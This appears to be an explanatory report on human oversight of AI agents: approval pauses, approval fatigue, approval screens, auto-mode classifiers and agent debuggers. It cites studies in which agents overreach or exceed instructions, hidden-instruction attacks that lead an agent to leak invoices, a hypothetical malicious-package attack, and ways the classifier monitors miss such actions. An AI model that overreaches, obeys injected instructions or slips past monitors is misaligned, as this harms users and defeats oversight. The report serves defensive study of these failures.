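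A paused run needs to survive restarts because people may take hours to answer, and servers rarely run that long without interruption. The OpenAI Agents SDK can convert the whole paused run to text, which the application stores in a file or database. The Claude Agent SDK normally keeps its process running during the wait, but a developer can have the process exit and resume later from the saved session. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that Inspect saves checkpoints only between turns, where a turn is one round of the agent's loop. After a crash, the model has to generate its response again and may request something different, so the reviewer has to decide again.

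The documentation gives no default deadline for any of these pauses, so a forgotten request can look like a slow run. UK AISI's *Control Channel* notes that Inspect doesn't log a tool call until someone has approved it, so a run left waiting for approval overnight would appear idle. Inspect's status list shows that such a run is waiting for approval and how long it has been waiting. Inspect can also notify people through Slack or email.

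Developers can add a deadline themselves. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, documents one kind of approval that lasts until a configured expiry and another that can wait for months or years. A request that reaches its deadline should normally be refused. If a refund request is refused this way, the customer waits longer for the money, but if it is approved by default, the shop pays a refund that nobody has reviewed.

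### Pausing and stopping

Pausing keeps a run ready to continue, and stopping ends it. In practice the difference can be confusing, because software uses "pause" for several operations. Inspect usually runs many agents at once and offers four commands:

| Command | New runs | Runs in progress | Can work continue afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None start | Carry on | Yes |
| Pause now | None start | Halt at their next model call | Yes |
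| Drain | None start | Finish normally | Only through a retry, which starts the runs that were still waiting |
| Cancel | None start | End early | Only through a retry |

The ordinary pause lets the agent already at work carry on, so it won't stop that agent from taking a harmful action. Even "pause now" lets a running tool finish. If an operator gave that command during step 7, the refund would still go out, and the run would halt before the model's next response.

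Cancelling may not stop a tool either, because Inspect sends the tool a request to stop and some code never responds to it. When an operator cancels a single tool call, the model receives a message that the command timed out. If the payment company had already accepted the refund, this message would be misleading, and the model might well request the same refund again. The operator should check the payment company's records before letting the run continue.

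An operator can also interrupt an agent and redirect it with a message. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes how Inspect logs the interruption and the message. Intervening this way works only if the agent's loop supports it. Otherwise, the operator can watch or cancel the agent but not redirect it.

Pausing is better than stopping when the run is sound and only a decision is missing. Stopping the refund run after step 3 would leave customer A with a refund and no email, and an employee would have to finish the job by hand. Stopping is safer if hidden instructions have taken over the agent, but besides ending the loop, someone has to end the programs the agent started and revoke its credentials.

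### What continues while the run waits

A waiting harness holds back only its own next step. Several other things carry on:

- **Background processes.** A script that the agent started earlier may still be changing files, including files that the approver has just read. If the machine shuts down during the wait, the opposite problem arises. Inspect restores messages and selected folders, but not running programs or open connections.
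- **Sub-agents and parallel calls.** One request may wait while others proceed. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a person can settle some requests and leave the rest, and the settled calls can go ahead.
- **Scheduled jobs.** The shop's own systems keep billing customers, correcting errors and sending messages.
- **Sessions and credentials.** A login may expire before the answer comes. Developers shouldn't solve this by saving passwords with the run, because anyone who can read the saved state could then read them too.
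- **Changes to the agent.** A developer may release a new prompt or tool definition while old requests are pending. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run and resuming the run with the matching version of the code.

### Approvals that go stale

Suppose that at 17:00 the harness requests approval to refund a $15 duplicate charge on account C. Overnight, the shop's billing system detects the same charge and refunds it. At 9:00 the next morning, an employee approves the harness's request. The refund was correct at 17:00, but issuing it now would refund customer C twice.

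LangChain therefore advises developers to read outside facts again after a long pause, and to confirm that any permission that could have changed still holds. For a refund, the harness could proceed as follows:

1. Before asking, save the facts on which the decision depends: the account, the amount, the charges and any earlier refunds.
2. After the approval, look up the account again.
3. If anything relevant has changed, discard the approval and ask again with the new facts.
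4. Check that the employee is still allowed to approve refunds.
5. Send the refund.

In LangGraph, the first lookup has to be in an earlier node than the interrupt. If both were in the same node, resuming the run would repeat the lookup and replace the facts that the employee saw with new ones, so the comparison in step 3 would show no difference.

The data could still change in the short time between the second lookup and the payment. Only the payment system can guard against this, for instance by refusing to refund more than the original charge. LangChain similarly advises that if revoking a permission must take effect immediately, the permission should be checked where the action takes effect.

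Some companies handle approvals in a separate system, such as the one they use for support tickets. In that case, LangChain suggests treating the resume command only as a sign that the employee has come back. The harness should then look up the decision in the approval system and pause again if there isn't one yet.

Approvals that cover later calls are particularly likely to go stale. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a reviewer can approve a tool for the rest of the run, and that approval still applies if the application saves the run and resumes it days later. An employee who chose this option for the correct refund on account A would also have approved the wrong one on account B. In LangGraph, an ordinary answer to an interrupt does not carry over if someone replays or forks the run from a point before it, because the interrupt triggers again and needs a new answer.

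### Choosing where to pause

A common approach is to sort tools into groups. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* classifies tools as read, write or delete, and administrators set each tool to run silently, ask first or never run. In a Microsoft tutorial, the agent can search documents but cannot delete a database, and money transfers and emails go to a person for review.

These groups are a useful start, but the type of action is an imperfect guide to the harm it can do. Under GitLab's definitions, creating a draft and sending a message would probably both count as writing, although only the draft is easy to take back. It is better to ask directly whether the company can undo the action and whom it reaches:

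1. List every tool, including what its arguments allow it to do. A tool that executes shell commands can do almost anything.
2. Let an action run if it only reads data, or if the company can restore the earlier state itself and nobody outside will notice.
3. If the company could undo an action but many people depend on the result, as with a change to a live website, pause or limit the change to a small part first.
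4. If the company can't undo an action and it reaches other people, pause immediately before it, once the agent has gathered the evidence.
5. Block an action that no run should ever need. There is no reason to ask someone about deleting the customer database.
6. Decide what happens to tools that are not on the list. Microsoft's sample policy allows them, so a newly added tool would run unsupervised. Refusing them, as Inspect does, is safer.

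Applied to the refund run, the procedure gives these results:

| Steps | Action | Can the shop undo it? | Who is affected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 12 | Prompt and model responses | Yes | The shop | Continue |
| 2, 5, 9 | `look_up_charges` | It changes nothing | Nobody | Continue |
| 3, 7, 10 | `issue_refund` | No | One customer each | Pause before execution |
| 4, 8, 11 | `send_email` | No | One customer each | Pause, unless the refund's approval covers it |

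Following this literally requires six pauses. The shop can reduce them to three if the email is a fixed text with only the approved amount and order number filled in, because the employee can then approve the refund and the email together. An email that the model writes freely needs its own approval, because it could contain a promise to the customer that the shop never agreed to.

Fewer pauses may also help people consider each one properly. The shop could have the agent look up all three accounts first and then request the three refunds together, so the run would pause only once. The approval screen could list the order numbers side by side, which would make the two different orders on account B easier to notice. The employee must still be able to refuse one refund and allow the others.

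Alternatively, the harness could compare the order numbers itself, issue refunds where they match, and pause where they differ. In this run it would pause once, for the refund on account B. However, it would let through every error unrelated to order numbers, such as a refund for a charge the shop had already refunded.

Any rule that lets small actions through also needs a limit on their total. With a $50 threshold, an agent stuck in a loop could send a thousand $40 refunds without pausing. Microsoft's sample policy limits the number of tool calls to ten. For refunds, a limit on the total amount per run and per day would be more useful, because the shop's loss depends on the money sent.

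## Getting a considered decision from the person who approves

A pause before step 7 of the refund run lets an employee stop the wrong refund, but it doesn't help if the employee approves out of habit or can't see that the two charges belong to different orders. In experiments published in 2026, people approved many requests they should have refused, and they did worst in the experiment where harmful requests were rare.

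### Answering every prompt or setting rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for people to control an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Examples of overreach included reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

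One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the necessary actions fitted no category and ran automatically.

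| | Every action prompted | Model sorts first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

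Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most overreach came back to them as requests for approval, and they approved two thirds of those requests. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two of the seven overreach actions without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

It is unclear why this group approved more often, because its members saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask". Yan also assigned the last recruits to this group to even out the numbers, so assignment was not fully random. The result was similar without those recruits.

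Not every approval of overreach was a mistake, because Yan judged actions by the assigned task and a participant may have been happy with some extra help. In the group that answered every prompt, 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 20.6% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Participants' real money and messages were also not at stake. The 40.3% average therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which people approve harmful actions in general.

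Approval errors add up quickly over a run. Suppose an agent proposes two harmful actions, and the approver lets each through with probability 0.403, independently of the other. The approver refuses both with probability 0.597², or about 0.36, so at least one gets through about 64% of the time. At the rate for the public post, that figure would be 37%.

The arithmetic assumes the two decisions are independent, which is probably wrong for a real person, because someone who isn't reading the prompts is likely to approve both actions. If the two decisions always went the same way, at least one harmful action would pass 40.3% of the time. A second prompt to the same employee would then add no protection.

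### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, with the amount, recipient or data involved, but people who supervise coding agents often see only a command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused files, for example by deleting, overwriting or leaking them. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without any approval.

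Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, actions ran without a prompt because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. A few reports involved both problems. One Codex prompt showed a dense line of shell script, with a file check, a text replacement and a search, that only changed one word in a file. Another prompt was for running `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

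These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval prompts fail, because few people write publicly about one that worked. They also include 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. But they suggest that some users who approved a harmful command had no practical way to tell it was harmful.

A prompt that describes an action accurately can still mislead if the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all as expected, and only the file's history shows that the user forbade sending its contents. The request to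 refund customer B has the same problem.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments of the tool call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
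| User's instructions and full log added, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's restriction verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. Below this was a plain-language explanation that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting log entries. The volunteer had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

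Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. Of the last two screens, the new one did better by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

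The last screen also doubled the time per decision compared with the short description, and volunteers refused seven more of the 120 legitimate requests. If only one request in a thousand were harmful and these approval rates stayed the same, reviewers using the last screen would refuse, on average, 0.3 more harmful requests and 58 more legitimate ones per 1,000. That may be worthwhile for large payments, but not for every edit to a file.

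### Approval fatigue

Participants in both experiments had little to do except judge requests, and harmful ones were common. In ordinary work, people answer prompts while thinking about something else, and nearly all of the requests are harmless. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as someone answers many such prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment closer to those conditions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

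This drop is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in agent work. But fatigue doesn't explain the whole problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have cared less about damage than they would with their own files, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

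Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. It did not say how many testers saw the command early and how many late, or whether the timing was random. If testers who worked faster reached 50 prompts more often, some of the drop could reflect haste rather than fatigue.

The three experiments produced very different refusal rates:

| Setting | Harmful requests shown | What participants were doing | Harmful requests refused |
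|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated day, every action prompted | 7 of 18 | Supervising an assistant | 60% |
| Short description on the approval screen | 6 of 12 | Reviewing requests | 45% |
| Combined consequence on the approval screen | 6 of 12 | Reviewing requests | 76% |
| Coding sessions | 1 per session | Coding | 14% |

The people, tasks and definitions of harm also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to rarity alone. Still, the last row is probably the best guide to how a busy developer handles routine prompts. An employee whose only job is to review refunds might do better, at least for the first few dozen.

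*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), which Yan cites on fatigue, is a modelling paper, not a human study. A company can use a model to plan how many prompts to send if attention falls at a given rate, but that rate has to come from observing people.

A high approval rate in normal use is weak evidence that people approve prompts carelessly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. How often people avoid prompts is stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

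### Less scrutiny or a different kind of scrutiny

Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, described in the first section, show the same move away from approval prompts. As users gained experience, the share of sessions with full auto-approval roughly doubled to over 40%, while interruptions rose to about 9% of turns.

Experienced users may scrutinise actions less. With full auto-approval, nobody looks at an action before it happens, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns finish without stepping in. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that these users have switched to active monitoring.

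The reasons for interruptions give this second reading some support. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32%). But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform Claude this way in only about 3% of turns.

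Several things are missing from the data that would help to decide between the readings:

- The two trends are separate averages, so they don't show whether people interrupt more in the sessions where they have turned prompts off.
- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however closely they watch.
- Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked.
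- People who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, and they may have worked differently from the start.
- Nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to notice.

Both readings could be right, since a developer may follow the general direction of the work more closely while paying less attention to each command. That is a reasonable way to supervise reversible edits, but not actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds.

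The pattern may also differ outside coding. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom also worked there. These developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, monitored it in progress and reviewed the result, so approving single actions was a small part of their oversight. The developers Epperson and colleagues interviewed also wanted to step in during a run.

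The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, though tests only find the errors that someone thought to test for. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Their interviews support the idea that experienced users stay involved, but interviewees can't report mistakes they never noticed.

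### Fewer prompts and more useful ones

Asking for approval less often may not be enough on its own to counter fatigue. In Yan's experiment, people who had help from a model answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the group that answered every prompt. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day.

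Standing rules can reduce prompts further, but only "allow" and "never" rules decide requests in advance. Yan suggests the settings page could show examples of the requests an "ask" rule would send back, so people know what they are choosing. The software could also propose narrower rules based on past decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. For reversible actions, it could give the user a short countdown in which to cancel.

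Rules also depend on software to recognise which actions they cover. Yan tested a language model that sorted 120 tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A rule the harness can check exactly, like the earlier comparison of order numbers, would be more dependable.

Approving a plan is another way to replace many small decisions with one larger one. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently engage with plans, but the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more harm. Many rejections may be requests for a different approach, and Anthropic has not published a test with dangerous plans.

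A sound plan can also lead to a wrong action. In the refund run, the plan would be to look up three accounts, refund any duplicates and email the customers. An employee would rightly approve it, because the mistake on account B appears only after the lookup. Asking for approval after the lookups would be more useful, as with the single pause for all three refunds described earlier.

People can review an agent's actual changes to files instead of a prediction of them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or discards them. During the run, it asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, which a later review couldn't undo. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, with fewer interactions.

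Another test used 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden harmful side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the effect and reversed it. In the other three, the harmful changes were still waiting for the user's final review, but no users took part, so it is unknown whether people would have spotted them. A file system can't hold back a payment that has already left the shop, but the shop could queue refunds and send them only after such a review.

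### Leaving routine decisions to a classifier

A classifier here is a language model that decides whether an action may run. Claude Code has one in auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that until then, users couldn't start a large task and walk away unless they bypassed the approval prompts. Codex has a similar feature that hands approvals to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

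Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Tools that only read or search run without a check, and so do actions that the user's narrower rules allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
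4. If the first pass flags an action, a second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.
5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The second pass reduces interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second pass raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

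In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tools' results because they may contain hidden instructions, and the agent's text because it might persuade the classifier to allow something harmful. This makes sense for coding but would be a poor way to check refunds. The classifier would see a request to refund duplicates on accounts A, B and C, followed by a $60 refund on account B. It would not see the order numbers, so it would probably allow the payment.

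A later version of auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. According to Anthropic, its classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

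A person who only repeats the classifier's work therefore adds very little. They may also approve an action that was correctly flagged. In Yan's second group, the model referred every case of overreach to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. If the software had refused all ten referred actions, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three necessary actions. In auto mode, a block usually stands, and the agent has to find another way.

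Evidence from real use is less clear. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

Anthropic also commissioned tests in which none of 720 hidden-instruction attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval prompts don't work but asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a possible attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download a helper package before running the project's tests, and the package steals data. He would rather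 keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A monitor that tracks where data came from can catch some errors that auto mode's classifier can't detect. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, two small models attempted tasks containing hidden instructions. Without the monitor, they carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the monitor could block actions, those counts fell to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The monitor interfered with harmless tasks much more when its records were incomplete and it blocked whatever it couldn't verify, which reduced their completion rate to 76.7%.

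### An approval screen for the refund

Refunds above a certain amount, and cases that software can't settle, will still need a person. For the request at step 6, a screen based on the design by Hossain and colleagues could contain the following:

| Part of the screen | Content for account B |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Refund duplicate charges on accounts A, B and C and tell the customers" |
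| Exact action | Refund $60 to customer B's card; the shop cannot reverse this |
| Evidence | 4 March, $60, order 5002; 4 March, $60, order 5003 |
| Combined consequence | The customer will get back the payment for one of two different orders |
| Missing evidence | No record that the customer cancelled or returned either order |
| Choices | Refuse and give a reason; ask for more information; approve this refund only |

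The harness should use the billing records to describe the consequence. If the agent described it, the screen would probably repeat the claim that the second charge was a duplicate. Each statement should also link to its source, because a confident summary can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were mistaken. Their experiment did not include deliberately false summaries, and they call for a test that does.

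The employee also needs enough time. At the experiment's median of 33 seconds per request, one person could decide about 110 requests an hour if they worked without a break. The nine-second decision in the earlier log entry would deserve a closer look, although a quick decision may be right when the order numbers are easy to compare.

To measure whether its employees read the screen, the shop can occasionally add a harmful request that cannot execute, as Anthropic's vendor did. It would need many such requests to judge one person, because an employee who refused 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a true refusal rate from 70% to 97%. The log should label these requests as tests so that an auditor doesn't mistake them for real refund attempts.

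## Stepping through a run and editing it to find a fault

An approver pauses a run to decide whether one action should go ahead, while a developer might pause it to find out why the agent refunded customer B. The developer steps through the run one event at a time, changes something, and sees whether the agent then behaves differently.

### What counts as one step

A debugger for agents treats a whole model call or tool call as one step, because stepping through the harness line by line would mostly show how it contacts the model and little about what led to the wrong refund.

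AgentStepper, which Hutter and Pradel built for coding agents, can halt a run before and after each of these calls. The developer adds four function calls to the agent's loop, roughly like this:

```python
prompt = debugger.begin_llm_query_breakpoint(prompt)
response = ask_model(prompt)
response = debugger.end_llm_query_breakpoint(response)

tool, args = read_tool_call(response)
tool, args = debugger.begin_tool_invocation_breakpoint(tool, args)
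result = run_tool(tool, args)
result = debugger.end_tool_invocation_breakpoint(result)
```

Each function sends its data to a browser window and can halt the run there. It returns either the original data or whatever the developer typed in its place, so the harness carries on with the edited version. The four halts allow different tests:

| Halt | What the developer can edit | A use in the refund run |
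|---|---|---|
| Before a model call | The prompt | Add a definition of "duplicate" and see whether the model still requests the refund on account B |
| After a model call | The response | Put a negative amount in the request and see whether the harness rejects it |
| Before a tool call | The tool or its arguments | Replace the refund with another lookup and see what the model does next |
| After a tool call | The result | Report that the refund failed and see whether the model requests it again |

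A run in AgentStepper is always paused, stepping or running. When it is paused, the developer can read and edit the current event. When it is stepping, it executes one event and waits. When it is running, it continues until the developer pauses or steps again. The refund run has ten model calls and nine tool calls, so stepping through all of it would mean 38 halts. A developer should step through it with a harmless imitation of the payment tool.

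After each tool call, AgentStepper also commits the agent's files to git, a program that keeps a history of changes. The developer can then see what every call did to the files, even if a later call overwrote those changes. A language model summarizes each event in one sentence, and the full text is available in a separate window.

Hutter and Pradel added AgentStepper to three existing agents. Each needed five to seven calls to AgentStepper's functions and 39 to 42 changed lines, spread over three to five files. The changes were small because each agent sends all its model calls through one function and all its tool calls through another. One agent, SWE-Agent, works on a copy of the code inside an isolated container, so Hutter and Pradel had to export its changes after every tool call. The line counts don't reflect the time needed to understand an agent's program, which would be shorter for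 its own developers.

### A study with recorded runs

Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in Hutter and Pradel's study. Half used AgentStepper, and half read the agents' log files in a code editor. In one task, they had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which SWE-Agent got stuck repeating the same edit. In the other two tasks, they had 12 minutes to find a bug in the program of an agent that had failed.

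| | Log files | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the questions | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts (17%) | 6 of 10 attempts (60%) |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The AgentStepper group has only ten attempts at finding bugs because Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew both agents.

The difference in bugs found is large but uncertain. For each bug, three of the five people using AgentStepper found it, compared with one of the six working without it. If AgentStepper made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 20% of the time. Hutter and Pradel report statistically significant differences for the bug tasks, but the results approach significance only if we pool the two bugs, which counts most participants twice.

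The AgentStepper group explored finished runs loaded into the tool, so they could not change a prompt and watch the agent respond. Nobody in the study stepped through a live run. The results therefore support AgentStepper's way of displaying a run, but provide no evidence that breakpoints, stepping or live editing help.

Hutter and Pradel's explanation of the results also suggests that the display helped. In one of the failed runs, a tool reported success although the agent's change had never reached the code. The git history made the missing change easy to see, and the one-sentence summaries saved people from reading long messages. A team could add both features to an ordinary log viewer that can't pause runs. They might help less in a viewer that already has search and filters, because the comparison group had only raw log files.

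### Going back and editing a message

The developers that Epperson and colleagues interviewed often saw agents make a sensible plan, carry out the first few steps and then get stuck. To test a fix, they had to restart the run and wait for it to reach the same point, where the error might not recur.

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to shorten this process for teams of agents. A developer can pause the team and deliver the messages between agents one at a time. The developer can also return to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there on a new branch. AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message so that the developer can go back. A diagram shows the branches as parallel columns.

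Fourteen people took part in a two-stage study of AGDebugger. In the first stage, six of them looked for errors in the two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages described earlier. Each person had 15 minutes per run and used the full tool for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the diagram, for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions. With the full tool, they spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they made their first edit. Five of the six still preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages.

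The other eight participants received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the correct answer. One task was to find how many times a baseball player batted in the 1977 season, given only that he had the most walks on his team. Participants made 24 edits of three kinds:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example from the study | Equivalent in the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
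| Add specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks and read the first row | State that duplicate charges share an order number |
| Simplify the instructions | 5 | Ask only for the player with the most walks | Ask only whether account B has a duplicate charge |
| Change the plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics instead of searching the web | Look up all three accounts before issuing any refund |

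Two of the eight reached the correct answer, and both had edited a message near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that an edit late in a long conversation may have less influence because the model also receives all the earlier messages, but two successes are too few to confirm this.

Participants also struggled because they didn't know how the agents worked. Some told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites in one go, although it could handle only one task per instruction. None of the participants changed an agent's settings, and their comments suggested they were afraid of breaking something. The agents' developers would probably have done better.

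The study doesn't show how much the edits contributed, because nobody reran the same messages unedited. If each of the 24 edits led to one complete run, a success rate of about 8% without any edit would also have produced two correct answers on average. Epperson and colleagues report that the team consistently failed these tasks, so the true rate may well have been lower, but they don't give a figure. Participants rated going back and editing messages 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, but that rating doesn't measure whether their edits worked.

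### Working out whether an edit helped

Participants in the AGDebugger study were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference. The same prompt can produce different responses, so a run may succeed afterward for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Suppose the refund agent handles all three accounts correctly in 30% of runs. A developer adds a definition of "duplicate" to the prompt, runs the agent again, and it succeeds. This shows little, because the agent would have succeeded 30% of the time without the definition. Five runs with the edit are much more informative. If the edit had no effect, the number of successes would follow a binomial distribution:

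| Successes in five runs | Chance of at least this many if the edit has no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.24% |

The last figure is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Five successes are therefore good evidence that the edit helped, but they don't show that the agent is now reliable. An agent that succeeded only 55% of the time would still succeed every time in about 5% of sets of five runs.

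Trying many edits makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs and a developer tries ten edits that have no effect, running the agent once after each edit gives a 97% chance of at least one success. If the developer instead runs the agent five times per edit and accepts an edit only when all five runs succeed, the chance of accepting any of the ten falls to 2.4%.

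Developers rarely know the success rate without an edit, so they have to measure it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop. They restored the state before a chosen step, then let the agent continue five times with a replacement action and five times with its original one.

One of these runs, a 44-step attempt to compensate a customer for late deliveries, failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Replacing the email at step 43 made all five reruns succeed, compared with one of five without the replacement. After a refund amount was changed at step 42, none of the reruns succeeded, compared with three of five without the change. A developer who made an ineffective edit at step 42 and saw three successes could easily have mistaken it for a partial fix.

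The unedited success rate is somewhat uncertain because it was measured with only five runs. If the new email had no effect and six of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a 2.4% chance that all five runs with the new email were among the successes. That is still fairly strong evidence, but ten times weaker than if the developer had known the unedited rate was 30%.

Edited and unedited runs should start from the same step, because a success rate measured for unedited runs at one step may not apply to another. In the runs that Canale and Soulis kept, the agent succeeded 3.5% of the time when it continued from just before its first irreversible action, and 27.7% of the time from random steps. The gap is partly due to their choice of runs that rarely succeeded from just before that action. They also cite *Repair or Resample?* (2026), in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9%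 of failures in a different set of tasks.

The branches being compared should also start from the same restored copy of the state, because restoring a run can itself change what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored snapshots from 24 points in simulated runs and continued each with a fixed script instead of a model. Runs continued from the same snapshot always matched, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. A developer who compared an edited branch only with the original run might mistake such a difference for an effect of the edit.

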